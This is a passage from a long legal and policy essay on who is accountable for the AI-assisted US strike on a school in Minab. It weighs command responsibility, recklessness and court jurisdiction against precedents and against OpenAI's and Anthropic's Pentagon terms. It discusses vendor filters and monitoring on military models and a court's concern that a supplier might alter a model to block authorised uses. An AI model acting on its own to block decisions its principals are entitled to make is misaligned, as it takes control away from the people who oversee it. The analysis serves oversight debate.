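The anonymous sources in March blamed the analysts, those in July blamed senior commanders, and those in September stressed the staff's trust in Maven. Under Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, one junior person would end up with all the blame. That has not happened in public, perhaps because the fault is spread over so many years and offices that no junior person is an obvious candidate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, places the blame higher up. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, though he also described targeting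 as a career field that the military had let wither for two decades.

### What the UN mission found

The Human Rights Council set up the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protests, and most of the mission's September report concerns crimes by the Iranian government. The mission also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in the Minab strike. It reached a similar conclusion about a second strike that morning, on a sports complex in Lamerd, where it counted 22 dead. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

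The mission described the Minab school as clearly identifiable and found no sign of military use. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted "recklessly" anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not binding. By Shalev's account, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it had to judge what American officers knew without their help. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The White House called the council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings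 no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The passage Reuters quoted attributes knowledge of the risk to "the US". A state knows only what the people who work for it know, and here that knowledge was divided. The analyst knew in 2019 that the building had changed, and the commanders reportedly knew in 2026 that the records were old, but nobody is known to have had both facts. This does not necessarily clear the commanders, because someone can be aware of a serious risk without knowing where it lies. But it makes a finding against the country easier to reach than a finding against any individual officer.

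The mission also asked the United States to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). A government that has not accepted responsibility is unlikely to do so. Under Crootof's proposal, a victim's family would not need to prove fault, but they would still have to show whose missile it was.

### What Central Command changed

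Central Command has not formally admitted the mistake, but it has changed its procedures. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relied on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian life around a target and has tightened the rules for updating the information on a planned target before anyone authorises the strike.

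These changes are sensible, and the first gives Maven the function that some of the staff reportedly thought it already had. They would probably have helped in Minab, where a search of business listings was enough to find the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, which was the source of the error, so another program or a hurried officer who goes straight to the database would find the same wrong entries.

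More warnings also do little to stop a commander who is prepared to bypass them. If CNN's account is right, there were already plenty before 28 February. Requiring the commander to sign for each old record that goes forward unchecked, and to write down why, would address the problem more directly. It would take a few minutes per target, and an inquiry could later see who let the record through and why. None of the published accounts of the changes mentions such a rule.

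Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. Lewis considers the choice between human and machine less important than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Someone did check the results of the Minab strike, but only a few people have been allowed to learn from that review.

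### Kunduz, Kabul and the aid convoy

Three earlier strikes show what armies have done after admitting a mistake. None is known to have relied on software to recommend the target.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The intended target was a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had captured. The military's investigation found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and that a radio failure kept them from receiving the list in flight. When the coordinates led them to an open field, they looked for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. The ground commander who approved the attack could not see the hospital. Headquarters had it on the no-strike list but did not realise in time that the crew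 was targeting it.

The military published its findings in April 2016 and took administrative action against 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command. The military filed no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota that its operators had followed for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first but admitted the mistake less than three weeks later. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before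 the launch. He found no violation of law. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior generals' advice to discipline nobody.

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its route with the army, but the details did not reach the people directing the drones, who thought they had seen a gunman with the convoy. Four days later the army reported that the strikes had broken its own procedures. It dismissed two officers of the brigade involved, a colonel and a major, and reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the general in charge of the southern front.

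| Strike | People killed | Time until the military published an admission or findings | Known discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Findings after about seven months | 16 people, up to a general |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Admission after 19 days | Nobody |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Findings after four days | Two officers dismissed, three reprimanded, up to a major general |
| Minab, 2026 | At least 156 | Neither after nearly nine months | Nobody |

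Closeness to the decision did not reliably determine who was punished. The Israeli general in charge of the southern front received a reprimand despite being several levels above the drone crew, though the officers who lost their posts were closer to the decision. The Kabul team had one target, hours of video and very little delay, so they were nearer to the decision than almost anyone in Minab on every measure, yet none of them received a formal penalty. None of the three cases is known to have ended in a criminal trial.

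In Kunduz, Gaza and Minab, someone in the attacking military already had information that should have stopped the attack. In Kunduz it was on a list at headquarters, in Gaza it was in an agreed route, and in Minab it was in an analyst's note. Naming the approver as the responsible person would not have given the approver that information. In the Kabul strike, by contrast, the operators could see the evidence themselves and misread it, much as Ramos's platoon did.

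Four cases can disprove a general rule, such as that senior officers never answer for a remote strike, but they cannot show how often anyone does. All four are famous, and the typical mistaken strike may get no inquiry at all. They also involve two armies, several governments and very different amounts of outside pressure. The aid workers in Gaza included citizens of several allied countries, while most foreign journalists could not get into Iran, let alone reach Minab. The cases do not establish that AI is why there have been fewest answers about Minab, since a government could withhold an inquiry whatever tools its officers had used.

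## Whether criminal law reaches a distant commander

Governments are reluctant to prosecute their own officers for mistaken strikes, but even a prosecutor eager to try a general would need a crime that fits what the general did. The two possibilities are direct liability for the general's own act, usually an order, and command responsibility for subordinates' crimes that the general failed to prevent or punish.

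### The general's own order

Commanders who order an attack on a building they know is a working clinic normally commit a war crime, however far away they are. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo in the 1990s. In 2003 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. Other people had fired the weapons, but the judges found that he had ordered the campaign. On appeal the tribunal raised his sentence from 20 years to life.

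Autonomous weapons complicate direct liability because lawyers can disagree about who carries out the attack. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories on which the weapon itself acts. With decision support, one person orders the strike and another releases the weapon, so it is clear who acts, and the difficulty is establishing what they knew.

The general who approved building 137 thought it was a barracks. Someone who sincerely believes that does not intend to attack a clinic, even if the belief is careless. Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, applies the same reasoning to the school in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. Boothby thinks the strike was the war crime of attacking civilians only if somebody intentionally directed it at them with the required degree of knowledge. On that view, a commander who knows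 very little about a target has a good defence to that charge, unless the court accepts recklessness in place of intent.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

Command responsibility grew out of a case in which the commander's main defence was his distance from the crimes. General Tomoyuki Yamashita led the Japanese army in the Philippines in the last months of the Second World War, when Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. Prosecutors charged him with failing to control his men, not with ordering the killings. Yamashita replied that he had been in the mountains with his communications cut and had not known about the killings.

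An American military commission convicted Yamashita in December 1945, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now punishing him for losing control of his troops. The army hanged Yamashita in February 1946. The commission never made clear whether it thought he must have known about the crimes or that his ignorance was itself the offence, and lawyers have argued about that difference ever since.

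According to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), the doctrine first entered an international treaty in 1977, through Articles 86 and 87 of the First Additional Protocol. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report violations by the people under them. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

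The Yugoslavia tribunal worked out what this meant in the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The judges convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, as the guards' superior. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an influential local figure, because the prosecution had not shown that he controlled the camp.

In 2001 the appeal judges in the same case ruled that a commander can be guilty only if they had information that gave some warning of crimes, and not merely for failing to go looking for them. The information could be general, and the commander did not need to have read it, as long as it was available. One of the judges' examples was a commander who hears that some soldiers have been drinking before a mission.

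The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. A civilian superior is liable only if he or she knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 analysis of the Minab strike, wrongly applies the civilian test to military commanders, which understates their legal risk.

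### Software is not a subordinate

A prosecutor must first show that the accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime. The ICC's trial judges described this as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. Spadaro lists the signs they looked for, including the power to give orders, discipline or replace people, send forces into battle and withdraw them, and control the money.

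Some lawyers would apply command responsibility to machines. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argued that control over an autonomous weapon resembles an officer's command over soldiers, since a commander can direct the weapon, confine it to an area or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders do these things with every weapon they have. Software also lacks the common sense that soldiers' training builds on, and a commander cannot threaten it with punishment. This seems right, and it fits the doctrine's purpose, which is to hold a superior responsible for somebody else's crime, because software cannot commit a crime.

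In a headquarters that uses decision-support software, the analysts are already subordinates, so prosecutors do not need to treat the software as one. But some of the people involved in a targeting decision may work for someone else. In Minab, the label on the school reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose staff do not answer to Central Command. The engineers who decide whether a program flags old records may work for a contractor. The First Protocol covers "other persons under their control" as well as soldiers, so it might include a contractor who sits in the headquarters and takes the general's orders, but probably not a programmer who sends updates from another continent.

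### No crime below, no liability above

Command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. According to Spadaro, every element of the crime must be present, including the mental element, and the subordinate must be punishable for it. This is probably the largest obstacle to holding a commander criminally responsible for a mistaken strike. If the analysts who approved building 137 as a target honestly believed it was a barracks, and the pilot had only coordinates, none of them committed a war crime. There is then no subordinate's crime for which the general could be held responsible, however badly he or she supervised them.

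Oddly, this means a careless commander's guilt can depend on a subordinate's intent. Suppose an analyst deliberately puts a clinic on the target list, and the general carelessly fails to notice before it is bombed. The general may be guilty under Article 28, because a military commander is liable for crimes he or she should have known about. If the analyst made an honest mistake instead, the general is not guilty, even though he or she was just as careless and the clinic was still destroyed. Critics have long complained that the doctrine punishes superiors for more than their own fault. In AI-assisted targeting, it may more often leave them unpunished, because the usual failure involves a chain of people who each knew too little to have committed a crime.

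### What the general should have known

The superior must know about the subordinates' crimes, which is different from knowing about the target. A general who is told in a briefing that many records are old has been warned that there will be mistakes, but not that anyone is deliberately approving clinics as barracks.

The nearest equivalent to the drinking soldiers would be a report that analysts were marking targets as checked without opening the files. Software makes such reports easier to produce because it can log how long each file stayed open. Under the reasoning in Čelebići, a log the general could have read might count as available information even if the general never looked at it. That could lead armies to keep fewer logs, which would be a strange outcome.

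Technical ignorance is a weaker excuse. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that commanders often lack technical expertise. But a general can ask whether anybody opens the files without understanding a neural network, and under the "should have known" standard, failing to ask can be enough to establish liability.

### The remote commander in Bemba

The last element is a failure to take the necessary measures, and the ICC has directly addressed how a commander's distance from his troops bears on it. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba sent the Congolese militia he led into the Central African Republic to help the country's president against a coup. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo while his men murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the trial judges convicted him under Article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years.

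In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that part of the conviction went beyond the charges, and that the trial judges had taken too little account of the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where he had limited power to investigate. He had set up an inquiry, put a few soldiers on trial and written to outside officials. The majority said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list what else he might have done.

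A commander could try to exploit the ruling by staying away, sending some letters and later pleading distance. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. But remote commanders still have a duty under *Bemba*, limited by the powers they actually have.

Within that limit, the general with the list can do more before the strike than after it. The general can order from any distance that a building not be struck, so remoteness is no excuse for failing to prevent an attack. Configuring the software is also within a headquarters' power. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, notes that such systems can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks, and she considers failing to set them up properly a breach of the duty to take precautions. After the strike, the site may be in enemy territory, where the general can't send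 investigators. In that case *Bemba* might help the general, although most of the evidence about an AI-assisted strike is in the army's own computers.

### Whether recklessness is enough

If no subordinate committed a crime, the prosecution has to rely on the general's own order, and much then depends on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk of harm. The First Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In *Galić* the trial judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, collects other support for this reading. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town without meaning to kill civilians but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of doing so. William Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, said that "wilful"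 included "a high degree of recklessness", which suggests that a modest risk would not be enough.

The Rome Statute is narrower. Under Article 30, unless the treaty provides otherwise, the accused must act with intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is a stricter test than being aware that it might. Article 8, which lists the war crimes, uses the phrase "intentionally directing" for attacks against civilian objects. An officer who shells a house believing there is a one-in-three chance that a family is inside could be convicted at the Yugoslavia tribunal but acquitted at the ICC.

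Article 30 is hard to apply to long target lists. Even at an error rate of 1 per cent, the general's 200 buildings very probably include a mistake, and with 1,000 buildings the chance is above 99.99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that a general who approves such a list is aware that the force will bomb a civilian building in the ordinary course of events. But the general is 99 per cent confident about each building, and a general who approved only ten with the same care would be in no danger of conviction. It would be strange if the length of the list alone made a lawful campaign a crime. Recklessness is a better test here because it depends on whether the risk was justified. Under that test, it matters whether the general could have rechecked the worst records in ten hours or had no way of checking them.

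Failing to take precautions breaches the law of war but is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute. Rona helped draft the document that sets out the elements of each crime. In *The Iranian School Strike*, he recalls that the drafters deliberately left this failure out because they thought the standard too vague to send anyone to prison. According to Bo, a gross failure to verify a target can still be evidence that the attacker intended the harm or accepted the risk.

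### The lawyers on Minab

The UN fact-finding mission considered recklessness enough. More than 100 American-based experts in international law took a similar view in a statement of 2 April, which Kumar of Human Rights Watch quotes. They said the strike could be a war crime "if evidence is found that those responsible were reckless".

Bo went further in March, writing that the failure to check the school was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny that the people who chose the target had at least consciously accepted the risk. This inference is too quick, because recklessness requires that a person was aware of the risk. A painted wall in a satellite photograph proves that they could have learned the truth, but not that anyone looked at the photograph and thought about it.

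On the other side, Just Security argued that the strike fell well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It did not treat the strike as lawful, however, and found the failure to verify the target hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify it. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) found the UN mission's case on the strikes unconvincing, even though it calls the attack on Iran a crime of aggression and says the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes in it.

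Under the First Protocol, the mission's chosen charge of launching an indiscriminate attack requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. Planners who think they are bombing a naval base do not have that knowledge. Rona adds that lawyers normally use the charge for attackers who do not care what they hit. The US government has not released the facts needed to determine whether that describes the American planners.

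Most of these analyses date from before July, when CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If the report is right, it matters more than the painted walls, because it is evidence of the commanders' state of mind. It would make recklessness considerably easier to argue, but it would be much weaker evidence under Article 30, because a commander can know that a record is old without knowing that the building is a school.

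This depends on a fact Boothby had already identified. He wanted the inquiry to ask, among other things, whether the information available to the planners raised doubts about the building and whether those doubts reached the people deciding on the attack. He also thought the long military build-up had given the planners ample time for care.

More than one missile hit the school, and Just Security asks whether anyone learned what the first had struck before the others were launched. If someone did and let the next one go, the case could become simple, because that person would have had knowledge in the fullest sense. No evidence of that has come out, and the launch crew may have had no chance to reassess.

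### Gaps in American military law

An American officer would most likely face a court-martial, where the international argument about recklessness has little influence. According to Kumar, the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean intentionally or deliberately. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, poor military judgment, such as a mistake that kills civilians, does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. After Kunduz, the military said people typically reserve the label "war crimes" for intentional acts.

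The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American service members, does not list war crimes, so prosecutors charge ordinary offences. The former military lawyers Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham point out that a soldier who kills a prisoner faces the same murder charge as one who kills a spouse in Los Angeles. Ordinary offences work for the killing of a prisoner but work poorly for targeting decisions. Brian Cox, another retired military lawyer, is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, but he too says that murder and manslaughter charges are a poor fit for them.

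The code also has no general rule of command responsibility. Congress has enacted one, but it applies to the military commissions that try foreign enemies, such as those at Guantánamo Bay. An American commission can therefore hold an enemy commander liable for subordinates' crimes that he should have known about, while an American general facing a court-martial has to be charged on some other basis.

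According to Just Security, the realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the code. The prosecution would have to show that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a civilian building. This charge fits mistaken strikes far better than murder does, but it carries much lighter penalties and covers only people in uniform, not a defence secretary or a software company. Prosecutors would also have to identify a specific person with a specific duty, which is hard when a record has passed through several offices over many years.

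The separate federal War Crimes Act applies to civilians as well. According to Just Security, it covers murder, mutilation and the intentional infliction of serious injury, with an exception for collateral damage. Rona reads the act more broadly and concludes that failing to take adequate precautions is a war crime in American law. That conclusion rests on Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which the act incorporates and which requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings.

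Article 27 does not mention schools, so Rona has to count the one in Minab as a building dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly, and a defence lawyer would rely on that. The argument would be stronger for building 137, because the article protects hospitals and "places where the sick and wounded are collected". But the act does not say what state of mind the offence requires, and if a court required intent, most of what Rona finds in the act would no longer apply.

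### Four versions of building 137

The four versions below all end with the general's force bombing the clinic. They differ in who knew what.

1. *Nobody knew.* A fault in the database gave the six-year-old record a recent date, so it looked sound to everyone who checked it.
2. *An analyst knew.* One of the five analysts had read that the building was now a clinic, but was behind on the day's quota, passed it and told no one.
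3. *The general saw a warning.* The briefing stated that 20 of the records were more than five years old and that nobody had rechecked them. The general approved all 200 buildings.
4. *The general abolished the check.* A month earlier, the general scrapped a rule that analysts must recheck any record more than two years old, because it slowed them down. In its last month the rule had removed 3 targets out of 40. The new briefing gives no dates.

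The table gives the general's likely position, assuming that the courts follow the readings described above.

| | Own order, if recklessness is enough | Own order, under the Rome Statute | Command responsibility | Dereliction, under American law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| An analyst knew | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
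| General saw a warning | Arguably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| General abolished the check | Arguably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Uncertain |

If nobody knew, criminal law provides no basis for convicting anyone, and it probably shouldn't. The survivors might still have a claim to compensation under a scheme like Crootof's.

The analyst in the second version is the only person in any version who has clearly committed a serious crime. The analyst knowingly had the clinic destroyed, and the pilot's innocence is no defence, since people can commit crimes through others who do not know what they are doing. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and the analyst's crime could meet that requirement. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, the general would be liable only if he or she had access to some warning, such as earlier complaints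 that analysts were passing targets to meet the quota. At the ICC, a prosecutor could also argue that a general who sets a quota should have known what it would lead to. If the analyst belonged to another agency, the case against the general would probably fail because the general did not control the analyst.

When the general has seen the warning, command responsibility does not apply, because the staff did their job and told the truth, so the case is about the general's own order. At the 7 per cent error rate assumed earlier for the oldest records, the chance that at least one of the 20 buildings was a mistake is about 77 per cent. The staff had time to recheck the buildings, so approving them without a recheck looks like taking a conscious and unjustified risk. The defence would reply that the risk for any single building was only 7 per cent, which is not obviously the "high degree" that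 Fenrick had in mind. Under the Rome Statute the general would probably be acquitted, having never known that any particular building was civilian.

The general who abolished the check did more than anyone else to destroy the clinic, but is harder to convict than the one who ignored the warning. The analysts followed the new procedure honestly, so they committed no crime. The general saw no warning on the day, having abolished the check that would have produced one. Even a dereliction charge is doubtful, because an officer with the authority to abolish a rule may have had no duty to keep it. The wider duty to verify targets would remain, however.

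The prosecution's best argument is that the general knew what the check was for. The general had seen that it removed 3 of 40 targets in its last month, so knew roughly how many mistakes would now get through, and then approved a list full of old records. A court that accepts recklessness could convict on that. The case would be much weaker if the general had never seen the figure, or if one officer had abolished the rule and another had approved the list.

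Rona is more hopeful about reaching such people. He thinks those who set the policies behind the Minab strike may be more exposed than those who carried it out, since a commander who knew or should have known that a policy would lead to deadly violations could face prosecution. A subordinate who followed an order that was not obviously unlawful would usually have a defence. This is persuasive as a view of who deserves blame, but command responsibility requires subordinates to have committed crimes, not just violations. Rona's argument therefore depends on either his broad reading of the War Crimes Act or proof that the policy-maker was personally reckless. Pete Hegseth, whose cuts stopped work on the no-strike list, would also benefit from the more lenient test for civilian superiors.

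Criminal liability depends mostly on what the general knew, so none of the results would change if the general had approved the list ten minutes before the strikes, or had been one rank above the pilot instead of three. A commander who fears prosecution therefore has a reason to know less, even though the duty to verify targets is meant to make commanders find out more. The "should have known" standard was meant to remove that reason, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime.

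### Which court could hear the case

The ICC is the obvious court for the general, but it can act only if the suspect's country or the country where the strike took place accepts its jurisdiction, or if the UN Security Council refers the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined, so Rona rules out the ICC for Minab. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, as Ukraine did before it joined. But that would also let the prosecutor investigate what Iranian officials did to protesters, so Tehran has a strong reason not to do it. The United States could veto a Security Council referral.

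Afghanistan joined the International Criminal Court in 2003, so the Kunduz strike fell within the court's jurisdiction, but its prosecutors never charged anyone over it. They can step in only when a country is unwilling or unable to handle a case itself, and they have to prove intent and knowledge under Article 30 of the court's statute.

In the United States the military decides whether to bring a court-martial, and the Minab inquiry may not help it much with that decision. Kumar describes the inquiry as an administrative investigation, and says that earlier ones, from the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 to a strike in Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, examined the rules of engagement without treating the strikes as possible war crimes. Boothby would pause an inquiry once it identified people who might have committed offences, to avoid prejudicing their trials. That could be a good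 reason to withhold findings, but no official appears to have given it for Minab.

Rona sees no prospect of a federal prosecution under the War Crimes Act during the present administration. But the act allows the death penalty when victims die, so no time limit applies in those cases, and a future government could bring charges. However, a president can pardon people before they are charged, which would rule out both a federal prosecution and a court-martial.

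That leaves the courts of other countries. All states have joined the Geneva Conventions, which oblige them to prosecute or hand over anyone suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality. Some countries' laws also cover other war crimes. A retired officer could be arrested while travelling abroad. Gulf News reports that the UN mission's findings could eventually support efforts to prosecute in international courts, and national prosecutors could presumably use them too. Prosecutors would still have to prove what a particular officer knew on the morning of the strike, and the records that would show it belong to the US military.

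## Whether wording about responsibility constrains anyone

To prove what an officer knew, a prosecutor depends on records that someone decided to keep long before the strike. Rules written in advance could require those records and specify who had to review what information. But many of the texts that governments and AI companies have published say only that a human remains responsible for the use of force. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike could have agreed to that statement in good faith and still acted as they did.

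Six questions help to show how much such a text demands:

1. Who is responsible? It could be one officer or a whole chain of command.
2. For which act? Approving a target, releasing a weapon and setting up the software are different acts.
3. At what moment must the person exercise judgment?
4. With what information about the target?
5. What record shows that they did so?
6. What happens to them if they did not?

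A text can leave some of these questions to another document and still be useful, as long as the other document contains the answers. Nobody expects a contract with a software company to name the colonel who approves strikes.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified military work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, suggests that this phrase could mean only that someone is accountable after force is used. Anthropic had asked for "proper oversight", which implies that someone is involved before or during the decision.

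The contract clause published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) does not mention responsibility. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI describes this red line as a ban on any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause is much narrower, because it prohibits that use only where those rules require human control.

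How much narrower the clause is depends on when Pentagon policy requires human control. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each use of force. If a weapon that hunts for missile launchers had passed the Pentagon's senior review, an AI model could probably direct it without breaching the clause.

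The part about other high-stakes decisions is more relevant to software that recommends targets. American doctrine gives the approval of a target list to the commander or a delegate, so a model presumably could not take over that approval if "policy" in the contract includes doctrine. But the general approved the 200 buildings, so everyone would have complied with the clause even if OpenAI's model had found the buildings, ranked them and written the one-line summaries. The clause does not limit how many targets a person may approve at once, or require that the person see how old the evidence is. Its sentence on testing applies to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which do not obviously include a program in a headquarters.

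OpenAI replies that the clause is only one of several protections. The models run in the cloud, not on the weapon. OpenAI controls the filters and monitoring programs around the models, which it calls the safety stack, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. It says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the terms. If the Pentagon broke the contract, OpenAI could end it.

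The cloud argument is weak for autonomous weapons and weaker still for target recommendations. The Decoder and Astral Codex Ten note that a drone could receive its targeting decisions from a distant server. A headquarters is even easier to connect. Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that large models in the cloud already do much of the identification, tracking and analysis before a strike.

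The published wording only partly supports the argument about present policy. The contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence on testing. The permission for "all lawful purposes" and the phrase "Department policy" are undated. A national security lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. This has mattered in practice since June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the update loosens the directive, the contract would stay as strict as before on OpenAI's reading, but would loosen too on the critics' reading.

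The safety stack is the better reply. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, says the Pentagon objected to usage policies meant to govern its operational decisions, not to models refusing particular requests. She also says technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. That is plausible, because a filter can act at once, whereas a clause works only if someone notices a breach and is willing to lose a customer over it. But OpenAI does not say in its announcement that its models will refuse to find or rank targets. A filter can also check only what passes through the system, so it might detect a request for 200 targets but not that the general read one line about each.

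The negotiations showed that the Pentagon will accept more precise wording. Within days of a public backlash over surveillance, OpenAI and the Pentagon added terms that ban the deliberate monitoring of Americans, including monitoring with personal data the government has bought. The published additions do not cover weapons or targets.

### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic wanted outright bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, even where the law allowed them. It said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, does not oppose the weapons in principle, according to The Decoder.

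Mulligan countered that anyone who distrusts the government's reading of contracts has no reason to think Anthropic's terms would have held. The Decoder replied that an explicit ban leaves less to interpret. Both points have some merit. An inspector could check compliance with Anthropic's ban by finding out whether a weapon was fully autonomous, without working out what Pentagon policy required. But the inspector would still need access to classified systems, and somebody would have to act on the finding.

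Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms barely differ for software that recommends targets. Commanders were already using Claude in Maven to list and rank targets, and neither of Anthropic's two exceptions covered that. The general's approval of building 137 would have complied with either company's terms.

When Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for companies from hostile countries. The Pentagon used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so the Pentagon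 can keep removing Claude from its systems. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, and no later ruling appears to have changed this.

These cases are about the designation and do not settle how much oversight a strike needs, but the appeals ruling bears on OpenAI's reliance on its own filters. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it stopped performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". If the Pentagon's own view of what is authorised carries that much weight, a company whose filter rejected a lawful target list might face the same accusation, even if its contract gave it control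 of the filter.

The Pentagon's underlying complaint, that a private supplier should not decide how a country fights, is reasonable, and it is also a good argument for putting the rules into law.

### The UN drafts

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 the members endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle rules out blaming the software but does not specify which person is responsible.

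Later drafts became more specific. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group that runs the talks, would oblige states to ensure individual accountability within a human chain of command. Under the draft, a person should assess the legal obligations, and states should train people, reduce automation bias, and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. States must have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. The limit on the number of attacks is close to a limit on targets per approval, one of the four measures of distance. But the text uses "should" for most of the practical measures and "must" mainly where the law already imposes a duty.

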